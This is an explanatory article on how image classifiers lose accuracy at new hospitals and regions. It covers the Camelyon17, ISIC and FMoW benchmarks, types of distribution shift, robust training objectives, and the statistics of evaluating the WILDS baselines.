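# Image classifiers at new hospitals and in new regions: the Camelyon17, ISIC and satellite land-use benchmarks

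## Why an image classifier can fail at a new hospital or in a new region

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, such as tumour or normal tissue, melanoma or harmless mole, and school or shopping mall. Developers build one by training a statistical model, now nearly always a neural network, on many labelled pictures. To test it, they usually hold back some of the labelled pictures and count how many the model classifies correctly. These test pictures come from the same hospitals or parts of the world as the training pictures, and the model often does much worse on pictures from elsewhere.

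Three public image collections are used to measure this loss. Camelyon17 consists of microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast-cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive holds photographs of skin lesions from several clinics. Functional Map of the World (FMoW) contains over a million satellite images from more than 200 countries, taken between 2002 and 2018. Each image is labeled with the use of the building or land it shows.

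A *domain*, or environment, is a group of data with a common origin or condition, such as images from one hospital, one clinic, or one continent in one year. *Distribution shift* is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. An *in-distribution* test uses new images from the training domains, while an *out-of-distribution* test uses images from a shifted source.

### What differs between sites

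To make a pathology image, a laboratory preserves tissue in a chemical fixative, slices it thinly, stains it with dyes that make the cell nuclei stand out, and scans the glass slide. The resulting whole-slide image is far too large for a classifier to process at once, so developers cut it into small squares called patches. Laboratories differ at every step. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) lists fixation, processing, staining and scanner hardware as common sources of "batch effects", which are traces in the image that come from the institution and not from the patient's biology. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the variation between the Camelyon17 hospitals to staining, based on earlier experiments.

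A change of scanner can by itself sharply lower a model's performance. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested detectors of dividing cells on images from 200 breast-cancer cases and four scanners. It measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses cells or raises false alarms. Detectors averaged 0.683 when trained on images from the scanner they were tested on, and 0.325 when trained on images from a single other scanner. The loss can be smaller in other kinds of medical imaging. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that a change of scanner lowered performance in eleven of fourteen settings, but the loss was minimal for CT, moderate for X-ray and severe only for MRI. CT may suffer less because the look of its images depends less on parameters that vary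 between machines.

Newer and larger models still have this problem, at least in part. Pathologists now often start from a foundation model, a large network that has already trained on a wide range of unlabelled slides and turns each patch into a list of numerical features. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found that such models still carry scanner bias. In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025), the features cluster by hospital, and they often keep this information even after software has recoloured the slides to a common standard. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a test of 20 foundation models across 34 medical centres that found the same kind of weakness in every model. It also cites an experiment in which researchers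 digitised identical slides on different devices. The models' ability to rank cases hardly changed, but their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, shifted with the scanner. A stated risk of 90% then corresponds to different observed frequencies on different scanners, which a study that reports only ranking quality will miss.

Some clinics photograph skin with an ordinary camera and others with a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier whose built-in lamp may or may not give polarised light. Room lighting, camera settings and distance also change the colour and apparent size of the same mole. Satellite images vary with the sensor, the season, the height of the sun and the style of building. Koh and colleagues checked whether accuracy on FMoW fell suddenly after a new satellite, WorldView-3, came into service in 2014. It declined gradually, which suggests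 that the cause was slower changes on the ground rather than the new sensor.

Sites also differ in their patients. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, from 2025, compares test data from three sources. At Duke University 36 of 78 cases were malignant, at Emory University 27 of 103, and in data from the company iCAD 447 of 449. Emory's patients were younger than Duke's and iCAD's were older, and Emory had a higher proportion of Black patients than the original training set. All the models in the study performed worse on data from outside the site where they were trained. Because the sites differed in several ways at once, it is impossible to tell from these figures alone which difference caused the drop.

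### Covariate, label and concept shift

A domain is a joint distribution P(X, Y) over images X and their labels Y. It factors as either P(Y | X) P(X) or P(X | Y) P(Y). The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between domains.

Under *covariate shift* the images look different but an image still implies the same thing about its class:

$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X)$$

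*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as its usual causes. Under *label shift*, the class frequencies P(Y) change, but each class looks the same as before. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals with different rates of a disease that presents identically in both. FMoW also has a large label shift. Its African images contain far fewer recreational facilities and many more single-unit homes than those from other continents. Under *concept shift*, P(Y | X) itself changes. Koh and colleagues mention a project that used thatch and metal roofs to distinguish poor households from wealthy ones in Kenya and Uganda. In another country a metal roof may indicate a poor household, and recognising roofs more accurately would not fix the classifier's errors there.

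Label shift, here a change in how common a disease is, can cause errors even when diseased and healthy tissue look the same at both hospitals. Suppose a pattern is four times as common in diseased tissue as in healthy tissue. At a hospital where half the patients have the disease, an image with that pattern has an 80% probability of showing disease. At a hospital where one patient in ten has it, the probability is 31%. A model trained at the first hospital would still rank the second hospital's patients in the right order of risk, but it would wrongly label many healthy people as diseased.

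Papers differ on where a new scanner belongs in this scheme. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* counts it as covariate shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* puts it in a separate category, in which P(Y) stays the same but P(X | Y) changes because the same disease now produces a different image. To help decide, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) ask in *Causality matters in medical imaging* whether editing the image before it was labelled would have changed the label. It would if a dermatologist labelled a skin lesion by eye, but not if the label came from a biopsy, because the disease causes both the laboratory result and the lesion's appearance. Castro and colleagues also divide the shifts in medical imaging more finely, into changes of population, prevalence, acquisition (how the image was produced), annotation (how people labelled it) and manifestation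 (how the disease shows itself).

Real shifts combine these. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* points out that methods designed for a change in only P(X) or only P(Y | X) fail when both change. The same observed change in P(Y | X) may come from a change in the disease process, in some unmeasured factor, or only in how patients were selected into the data, and each cause calls for a different remedy.

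### Training and test data as mixtures of domains

Koh and colleagues describe all this with one piece of notation. Let each domain d have its own fixed distribution P_d of images and labels. Training and test data are then two mixtures of the same list of domains:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weight q_d is the share of the data that comes from domain d, and the weights in each mixture add up to 1. A new hospital is a domain whose weight is zero in the training data and positive in the test data. Research on distribution shift deals mainly with the following settings.

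| Setting | What changes | What the learner has during training | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | The test domains had weight zero in training | Labelled images from the training domains | Average accuracy on the new domains |
| Subpopulation shift | The same domains occur, in other proportions | Labelled images from every domain | Accuracy in the domain where the model does worst |
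| Domain adaptation | The test domain is typically new | Labelled images from the training domains, and unlabelled images from the test domain | Accuracy on the test domain |

Koh and colleagues set up Camelyon17 as a domain generalisation problem, in which a model is trained on images from some hospitals and tested on images from another. FMoW combines domain generalisation, because its test images are from later years than any in training, with subpopulation shift, because all the continents appear in both sets. Its main score is worst-region accuracy, the model's accuracy on the continent where it does worst. ISIC has no official split for testing such shifts, so a study's results depend on how it groups the images.

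Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) explain in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that domain generalisation is impossible without assuming that something stays the same between the training domains and the new one, because the learner has no data from the test domain. Algorithms differ in what they assume. Domain adaptation can rely on weaker assumptions, because a hospital that wants to use a model can usually supply unlabelled images of its own. By the reasoning of Castro and colleagues, these images can inform a model about the labels when the labels come from a test such as a biopsy. When the label is a person's reading of the image, more unlabelled images should in theory add no information about how the reader decides, though they may still help stabilise an imperfect model.

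### An invented example: two hospitals and a third

In a made-up example, a model trains on equal numbers of images from Hospital A, where 80% of the images show disease, and Hospital B, where 20% do. The hospitals use different stains, so their slides are easy to tell apart. If the model detects only the hospital, and labels every image from A "diseased" and every image from B "healthy", it scores 80% on held-out images from both. At Hospital C, the slides resemble those from A, but only 30% of the images show disease. The model labels them all "diseased" and scores 30%.

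Suppose the tissue also shows a real sign of disease, present in 75% of diseased images and 25% of healthy ones. A model that used only this sign would be 75% accurate at all three hospitals. It is the better model, but it scores five points lower than the hospital-recogniser on the held-out images. Combining the sign with the hospital's identity does not improve accuracy on those images. At Hospital A, an image without the sign still has a 57% probability of showing disease, and at Hospital B, an image with the sign still has a 57% probability of being healthy. The most accurate rule for A and B together therefore uses only the hospital's identity, and adding more images from A and B would not change that.

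A useless model can still have fairly high accuracy at one new site. If the slides at C had looked like those from B, the model that recognises hospitals would have scored 70% there while missing every patient with the disease.

Here the hospital's stain has a *spurious correlation* with the label, one that holds in the training data but not because of the disease. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a network that learns to tell cows from camels by the green or sandy background and then fails on a cow at the beach. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) warns that this can happen when one institution sends mostly malignant slides and another mostly benign ones. It also cites evidence that the medical centre can be predicted with high accuracy from the features of current foundation models.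 Chest X-ray models have likewise learned to detect the hospital.

### Four training objectives

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. It looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over all n training examples, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

ERM does not use information about which domain an example comes from. In the invented case, if the loss is the number of errors, ERM selects the hospital-recogniser (20% wrong) over the sign-reader (25% wrong).

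*Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average:

$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. Group DRO aims to prepare the classifier for any mixture of the groups. The worst possible mixture puts all its weight on a single group, so it is enough to consider the group with the highest loss. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appeared in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Group DRO at first did no better,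 because the network fitted every training image almost perfectly, leaving almost no loss to reduce in any group. When they stopped training early, Group DRO reached 86.0% in the worst group, compared with 6.7% for ERM stopped equally early.

Those groups were combinations of background and bird, and the choice of groups affects which classifier Group DRO picks. If each hospital is a group, the example's hospital-recogniser has a 20% error rate at both A and B and the sign-reader has 25% at both, so Group DRO picks the hospital-recogniser, as ERM does. If there are four groups, one for each combination of hospital and diagnosis, the hospital-recogniser is wrong on every healthy patient at A and every diseased patient at B, so Group DRO picks the sign-reader. Arjovsky and colleagues give a more general reason for caution. Under certain technical conditions, minimising the worst domain's loss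 amounts to minimising some weighted average of the domains' losses. Whatever the weights, the classifier will still rely on a misleading feature that helps in all the training domains.

*CORAL*, for correlation alignment, works on the features inside the network. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, devised it for domain adaptation. Their penalty compares the covariance matrices of d features in the labelled source data (C_S) and the unlabelled target data (C_T), that is, how strongly each feature varies and which features vary together:

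$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2} \lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2$$

The double bars with the subscript F stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the penalty adds up the squared differences between the matrices. Training minimises the classification loss plus λ times this penalty, where λ sets the balance. Neither term is enough alone. With only the penalty, a network could bring it to zero by giving every image identical features, which would be useless for classification. On Office, a dataset of everyday objects from three image sources, the method raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%. For domain generalisation, where no target images exist, researchers apply the penalty between the training domains and also penalise differences in the feature means.

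In the two-hospital case, the penalty has to include the means. If the stain is coded as 1 at hospital A and 0 at hospital B, its variance is zero within each hospital, so the covariance penalty does not affect it. The extended penalty does, because the means differ by 1. But the sign of disease is also more frequent at A (65% of images) than at B (35%), simply because more of A's patients are ill. CORAL therefore also penalizes this useful feature, though less strongly. Arjovsky and colleagues object to feature matching for this reason. The true cause of a label may itself be more common in one domain than another, and its distribution should not then be forced to be equal across domains.

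Their own proposal is *invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM. It asks for features Φ such that one and the same classifier w, placed on top of them, is the best possible in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{d} R^d(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^d(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\; \text{for every } d$$

R^d is the average loss in domain d. Solving this exactly would mean running one optimisation inside another, so the practical version turns the condition into a penalty. It fixes w at the number 1 and measures how much each domain's loss would change if one nudged it:

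$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{d} R^d(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0} \, R^d(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2$$

If the classifier is already the best one for a domain, a nudge gains nothing, the slope is zero and so is the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues motivate IRM with a numerical example in which a quantity Y is predicted from its cause X₁ and its consequence X₂. When the cause and the noise in Y each have variance 10, the best linear prediction gives the cause a weight of 0.09 and the consequence a weight of 0.91. When both variances are 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. These weights change with the domain, but a prediction from the cause alone always gives it a weight of 1, and IRM is meant to find this stable rule.

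IRM does not find the real sign of disease at the two hospitals. Its condition constrains a feature only where the same value occurs in more than one domain, and the stain of A never occurs at B. A single classifier that predicts an 80% chance of disease for A's stain and 20% for B's is optimal at both hospitals, so the stain meets the condition. The real sign fails it because an image with the sign shows disease with probability 92% at A and 43% at B. The label shift causes this difference. If half the images at each hospital showed disease, the sign would indicate a 75% chance of disease at both and the stain would predict nothing, so IRM would select the sign instead.

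Each of the four objectives therefore helps only if the domains differ in the way it assumes. When Koh and colleagues tested Group DRO, CORAL and IRM on Camelyon17 and FMoW, none beat ERM on either dataset. In Camelyon17, unlike in the invented example, recognising the hospital does not help a model predict the label. Koh and colleagues gave every hospital equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so a model that recognised only the hospital would score 50%. Any accuracy a classifier loses there is due to differences in how the slides look, not to different rates of disease.

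### How to measure the gap

The obvious way to measure the drop in accuracy is to test the same model on held-out images from the training domains and on images from the new domain. Koh and colleagues call the first, in-distribution test *train-to-train*. On Camelyon17, a model trained with ERM had 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital, a gap of 22.9 points.

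But the scores at the training hospitals and the new hospital come from different images, and the new hospital's may be harder. Koh and colleagues give an example from a dataset in which a model must find wheat heads in photographs of fields. In some regions farmers sow more densely, so the heads overlap. A model would do worse in those regions even if it had trained there, but the train-to-train comparison would count the whole drop as an effect of distribution shift.

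The best way to tell whether a new hospital's images are too hard or just unfamiliar is to train one model on images from the old hospitals and another on the same number from the new one, then test both on the same images from the new hospital. There are seldom enough labelled images for that, so researchers can use the *mixed-to-test* comparison instead. It adds some data from the test domain to the training set, often replacing part of the old data, and tests on the rest of the test-domain data. If accuracy rises sharply, the earlier errors came from unfamiliar images rather than images that were too hard to classify.

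For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. This raised accuracy on those nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, though the standard deviation between training runs was 9.8 points. A model trained on more slides from that hospital would probably do better. The experiment does not show whether the remaining gap to 93.2% is due to harder tissue or too few slides.

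For FMoW, which has more data, the control kept the training set the same size but drew half of it from the later years. Worst-region accuracy on the late images rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, a mixed-to-test gap of 16.3 points. The train-to-train comparison had put the gap at 26.0 points, based on 58.3% accuracy on images from the training years. Most of the drop is thus due to the shift, but the train-to-train figure alone overstates the effect of the shift by more than half. Some of the excess may again come from the control itself, since the mixed model has to fit old and new images at once.

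The control can also rule out distribution shift as the cause of poor performance. Koh and colleagues used records of police stops in New York to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not improve those results. They suspect that the data for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing, a problem that no method for handling distribution shift could fix.

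These comparisons are part of WILDS, the benchmark collection that Koh and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. Before WILDS, many papers on distribution shift used artificial changes, such as recoloured digits, or shifts from cartoons to photographs, and success on those did not reliably carry over to shifts that occur in practice. WILDS brought together ten datasets with shifts from real applications, including Camelyon17 and FMoW but not ISIC. It fixed the split into training and test data, the score and a standard model for comparison for each dataset. Version 2.0 later added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets so that they could be used for domain adaptation, but did not change the labelled data or the scores.

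To be included in WILDS, a dataset had to reflect a real use, give a learner several training domains with their identities marked, and show a large drop in performance. Koh and colleagues also looked at other real shifts, such as Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops from new users and later years, but found mostly modest losses and left them out. That is a reasonable way to build a test for new methods, but because they chose datasets with large drops, WILDS cannot show how often a move to a new hospital or region hurts performance.

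## Tumour detection at an unseen hospital (Camelyon17)

Camelyon17 has one of the largest accuracy drops in the WILDS collection, and accuracy at its test hospital varies widely between training runs that differ only in random seed. Its slides come from an earlier competition with a different aim.

### The original challenge

Breast cancer usually spreads first to the lymph nodes in the armpit. To check for this, surgeons inject a dye or radioactive tracer near the tumour and remove the node it reaches first, called the sentinel node. A pathologist then searches thin stained slices of the node for tumour cells. The search is slow, and small deposits are easy to miss. Bandi, Geessink and colleagues (2018), in *From detection of individual metastases to classification of lymph node status*, describe a competition they ran in 2017 to automate this search. They collected 1,000 whole-slide images,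 200 from each of five Dutch centres: two hospitals in Nijmegen, one in Utrecht, one in Arnhem, and a pathology laboratory in Hengelo.

Competitors had to determine how far each patient's cancer had spread. Pathologists call a deposit a macro-metastasis if it is more than 2 mm across, and a micro-metastasis if it is between 0.2 and 2 mm across or has more than 200 cells. Anything smaller counts as isolated tumour cells. The competition used five stages, from no tumour cells in any lymph node to metastases in four or more nodes, at least one of them a macro-metastasis. The organisers wanted a similar mix of stages from every centre, which real patients could not provide. They therefore created artificial patients, each with five slides from different people at the same centre.

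The score was the quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average squared difference between the algorithm's stage and the correct one, and D_e is the average expected by chance. Because the differences are squared, an error of three stages counts nine times as much as an error of one. The score is 1 for a perfect algorithm and 0 for guessing. The winning entry, from the company Lunit, scored 0.8993 and gave 76 of the 100 test patients the right stage. It was poor at finding the smallest deposits, correctly labelling just 11.4% of the slides that contained only isolated tumour cells.

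The training and test slides both came from all five centres, so the competition measured how well algorithms handled new slides from familiar hospitals, not how well they would do at a new one.

### From 50 slides to 455,954 patches

To learn to recognise tumour in small patches, a classifier needs training slides on which the tumour is marked. Trained observers had outlined the tumour deposits on only 50 of the 1,000 slides, ten from each centre. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018), in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, report that a second person checked the outlines. In unclear cases the observers could also look at a neighbouring slice of the same tissue, treated with a different stain that makes tumour cells easy to see.

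Koh and colleagues turned these 50 slides into patches in four steps.

1. They reduced each slide to a quarter of its full width and height, so that one pixel covers about a thousandth of a millimetre.
2. They cut the slide into overlapping squares of 96 by 96 pixels, moving 32 pixels at a time. Neighbouring patches share two-thirds of their area, but their central squares of 32 by 32 pixels do not overlap.
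3. They labelled a patch "tumour" if at least one pixel of its central square lay inside an outline. They labelled it "normal" if the central square had no tumour and at least 20% of it was tissue. They discarded the remaining patches, which were mostly background.
4. They kept almost all the tumour patches, and picked normal ones at random until each hospital had equal numbers of both.

This produced 455,954 patches, each about 0.1 mm wide. The central square that determines the label is about 0.03 mm wide, enough for a few cells. The border around it gives the classifier some context but does not affect the label, so a "normal" patch can have tumour near its edge.

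Some patches may be wrongly labelled "normal" because they contain tumour cells that nobody outlined. Bandi and colleagues describe the outlines as exhaustive, but Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, note that not all isolated tumour cells were outlined.

Most of the tumour patches come from large tumours. A round deposit 2 mm across has a hundred times the area of one 0.2 mm across, so it yields about a hundred times as many patches. Sixteen of the 50 slides contain only isolated tumour cells, but a classifier could miss every one of these cells and lose very little accuracy. High patch accuracy therefore does not show that a model can find the small deposits that the algorithms in the competition missed.

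All 50 slides also contain some tumour, so even the normal patches come from nodes that the cancer had reached. In practice, most sentinel nodes are healthy. Litjens and colleagues picked a larger share of slides with metastases than is typical, because a random selection would have needed far more slides to show the same variety of tumours.

### The official split

Koh and colleagues divided the patches by hospital.

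| Part of the data | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| In-distribution validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Out-of-distribution validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

The hospital chosen for the test was the one whose patches looked most different from the rest. It is unclear whether this difference comes from the stain, the scanner or both. The Utrecht and Hengelo centres each used their own model of scanner, while the other three centres' slides were all scanned in Nijmegen on one model. The released patches identify hospitals only by number, and Siddique and colleagues found no verified list matching the numbers to names.

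The score is average accuracy, the share of test patches that the model classifies correctly. Pathology studies often use more complicated measures that apply to whole slides, but Koh and colleagues wanted a dataset that researchers without pathology experience could use easily. Accuracy is a reasonable summary because there are equal numbers of tumour and normal patches.

The in-distribution validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches. Neighbouring patches overlap, so most of a validation patch may also appear in the training data. A model's accuracy on these validation patches is therefore probably higher than it would be for new patients at the same three hospitals.

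Siddique and colleagues divided the three training hospitals' data differently, so that no patient appeared in both training and validation. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, and tested it on three new patients from those hospitals. It classified 91.0% of these patients' patches correctly, but only 24% of the patches showed tumour. It recognised 98.9% of the normal patches and 65.9% of the tumour patches, so its accuracy would be 82.4% if the classes were equal in size. At the test hospital, where they are equal, its accuracy was 67.6%. Adjusted for class balance, accuracy therefore fell by about 15 points at the new hospital, compared with 23 points without the adjustment. Three patients are too few for a precise estimate, but part of the apparent effect of the new hospital may simply come from testing on new patients.

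### The 2021 baselines

Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 network from scratch for up to five passes through the training data. They used the fourth hospital to choose the settings that gave the best accuracy there and to decide when to stop each run. They then repeated the training ten times for each method. The numbers below are average accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation over the ten runs in parentheses.

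| Method | Test hospital | Validation hospital | Training hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 (6.4) | 84.9 (3.1) | 93.2 (5.2) |
| Group DRO | 68.4 (7.3) | 85.5 (2.2) | 93.7 (5.2) |
| IRM | 64.2 (8.1) | 86.2 (1.4) | 91.6 (7.7) |
| CORAL | 59.5 (7.7) | 86.2 (1.4) | 95.4 (3.6) |

CORAL, IRM and Group DRO were all slightly more accurate than ERM at the validation hospital, but less accurate at the test hospital. CORAL had the best average accuracy at the training hospitals and tied for the best at the validation hospital, but it was the worst at the test hospital, where it scored only 9.5 points better than guessing. Someone who chose a method by its accuracy at the validation hospital would have preferred CORAL or IRM to ERM and lost 6 to 11 points at the test hospital.

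The search for the best settings picked the weakest available penalty for both CORAL and IRM, which suggests that a stronger penalty did not help even at the validation hospital.

### Variation between training runs

The ten runs of each method differed only in the random seed, which determines details such as the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. For ERM, changing the seed alone produced a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the test hospital. If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten runs will typically differ by about 20 points. On FMoW, the satellite dataset, ERM's standard deviation was only 1.3 points.

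Koh and colleagues conclude that some of the trained models do well at every hospital, but that researchers cannot reliably identify them from accuracy at the training and validation hospitals. Stopping each run when it performs best at the validation hospital also makes the runs' accuracies more similar there than elsewhere. For these reasons, they ask researchers to submit results from ten seeds on Camelyon17, though three are enough for most of the other WILDS datasets. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, a researcher who ran three seeds and reported only the best would overstate a method's average accuracy by about 5 points.

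The large number of test patches can give a false impression of precision. If each patch were an independent trial, the standard error of ERM's accuracy would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.703 \times 0.297}{85{,}054}} \approx 0.0016,$$

or 0.16 percentage points. The standard error that follows from the variation between seeds is more than ten times as large:

$$\frac{6.4}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points.}$$

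To compare two methods, one has to combine their standard errors. For ERM and Group DRO this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{6.4^2 + 7.3^2}{10}} \approx 3.1 \text{ points.}$$

The same calculation for each method gives the following 95% confidence intervals for ERM's lead, in percentage points.

| ERM compared with | ERM's lead | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 1.9 | 3.1 | −4.5 to 8.3 |
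| IRM | 6.1 | 3.3 | −0.8 to 13.0 |
| CORAL | 10.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 to 17.5 |

ERM's lead over Group DRO is well within the noise, its lead over IRM is uncertain, and its lead over CORAL is too large to be explained by lucky seeds. Using the standard error of 0.16 points would have made even the lead over Group DRO look overwhelming, at more than eight times its standard error.

Small improvements are very hard to detect when runs vary this much. A researcher would need about 160 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points. Ten seeds provide little evidence of such a gain unless the training procedure gives steadier results than the 2021 baselines.

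In the mixed-to-test comparison by Koh and colleagues, adding one labelled slide from the test hospital to the training set raised accuracy from 71.0% to 82.9%, a gain of 11.9 points with a standard error of 3.7. This closed about half of the gap to the accuracy at the training hospitals. The slide held roughly 5,000 patches, about 6% of the test hospital's total and less than 2% of the enlarged training set. The researchers picked the slide at random but tried only one, so the standard error does not reflect how much the gain depends on which slide a hospital provides.

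### Ten slides from one hospital

More seeds would give a more precise average for these ten slides, but would not show how the methods do on other slides. Patches from one slide share the same stain, the same scan and often the same tumour, so a model tends to get many of them right or wrong together. If any two patches from the same slide have a correlation of ρ in whether the model is right, and each slide contributes m patches, the variance of the average accuracy grows by a factor of

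$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

The test hospital has about 8,500 patches per slide. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between patches from the same slide, the variance increases by a factor of about 850. The 85,054 patches therefore carry as much information as 100 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.16 to 4.6 points.

Siddique and colleagues measured this uncertainty by resampling patients. They repeatedly drew nine patient identifiers at random, allowing repeats, from the nine on the test hospital's slides, and each time recalculated the AUROC from all the patches of the patients drawn. The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random tumour patch higher than a random normal patch, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.766 at the test hospital, with a 95% interval from 0.500 to 0.845. At the validation hospital, which has eight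 patient identifiers, the interval ran from 0.393 to 0.869. Even with tens of thousands of patches, it is hard to rule out that the network does no better than chance for new patients at these hospitals.

The difference between two models can be estimated more precisely than the accuracy of either, because a difficult patient usually lowers both scores. Siddique and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.945 at the test hospital, and the interval for its lead over ResNet-18 was 0.108 to 0.432. The comparison is not entirely even, because they tried four versions of their own model and only one of ResNet-18.

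Extra slides from the same hospital would narrow these intervals but would not show how much accuracy varies between hospitals. The 2021 ERM models scored 84.9% at one unseen hospital and 70.3% at another. Koh and colleagues warn that testing at a single new hospital may not be enough. They also chose the test hospital because its slides looked unusual, so the result does not estimate accuracy at a typical hospital. The other 950 slides from the competition have no outlines, so they cannot simply be added to the test. Developers can use them as unlabelled training data, but in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, methods that learn from unlabelled data had only limited success across the collection.

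Ordinary training (ERM) gave very different results when researchers repeated it in 2026. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues also used DenseNet-121. Their model was 96.6% accurate in-distribution, and 78.7% and 67.3% accurate at the two unseen hospitals, a drop much like the one in 2021. The ResNet-18 of Siddique and colleagues scored 58.9% at the validation hospital, far below the 84.9% from 2021, and 67.6% at the test hospital. They did not use the validation hospital to choose settings or decide when to stop training, which may account for part of the difference. In *HypCBC* (2026), ERM reached 91.2% at the validation hospital and 94.0% at the test hospital, and its accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points over five runs.

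The test hospital, which looked the most unusual to people, was therefore the easier of the two for the ERM models in *HypCBC* and for ResNet-18. The low accuracy and wide variation between seeds in 2021 depended on how the models were built, including whether developers varied the colours of the training images or started from a pretrained model. WILDS keeps a separate leaderboard for methods that use either technique. Some later studies also changed the split, so comparisons between papers need care.

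### Accuracy when tumour is rare

Half of the patches in Camelyon17 show tumour. When a pathology department scans whole lymph nodes, the share is much lower, and most of a model's alarms may be false even if its accuracy sounds respectable. Let the *sensitivity* be the share of tumour patches that the model flags, the *specificity* the share of normal patches that it leaves alone, and π the share of all patches that show tumour. The share of alarms that are true is then

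$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}.$$

Suppose a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 70%, close to the 2021 result for ERM, and 1% of patches show tumour. Out of 10,000 patches, 100 show tumour and the model flags 70 of them. It also flags 2,970 of the 9,900 normal patches, or 30%. Only 70 of its 3,040 alarms, or 2.3%, are true. In the balanced test data, 70% of its alarms would be true.

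Balanced accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed tumours from false alarms. At the test hospital, ResNet-18 had a sensitivity of 44.5% and a specificity of 90.7%. A model with these two numbers swapped would have the same accuracy on the benchmark, but would make far more errors where tumour is rare, because it would wrongly flag 55.5% of normal patches instead of 9.3%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy, 50% tumour | Accuracy, 1% tumour | True alarms, 1% tumour |
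|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 2.3% |
| 44.5% (ResNet-18) | 90.7% | 67.6% | 90.2% | 4.6% |
| 90.7% (swapped) | 44.5% | 67.6% | 45.0% | 1.6% |
| 93.2% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 12.2% |

When 1% of patches contain tumour, ResNet-18 classifies about 90% of patches correctly, even though it misses more than half of the tumour patches. A program that called every patch normal would be right 99% of the time and find no tumour. The last row uses ERM's accuracy at its training hospitals. Even if accuracy did not drop at a new hospital, nearly nine out of ten alarms would be false.

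Models that fail at the new hospitals seem mostly to miss tumours rather than raise false alarms. ResNet-18 flagged only 27% of patches at the test hospital, where half the patches show tumour. Vadlamani and colleagues found the same tendency with DenseNet-121, whose average predicted probability of tumour at the two unseen hospitals was 34% instead of 50%. A threshold that suits the training hospitals may therefore be wrong for a new one. Lowering it would catch more tumours but also raise more false alarms.

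Tumour-free nodes, which the benchmark leaves out, would require the highest specificity. One square centimetre of tissue contains about 100,000 of the central squares that determine the labels. On a tumour-free node of that size, a model with 70% specificity would raise about 30,000 false alarms, and one with 99.9% specificity would still raise about 100.

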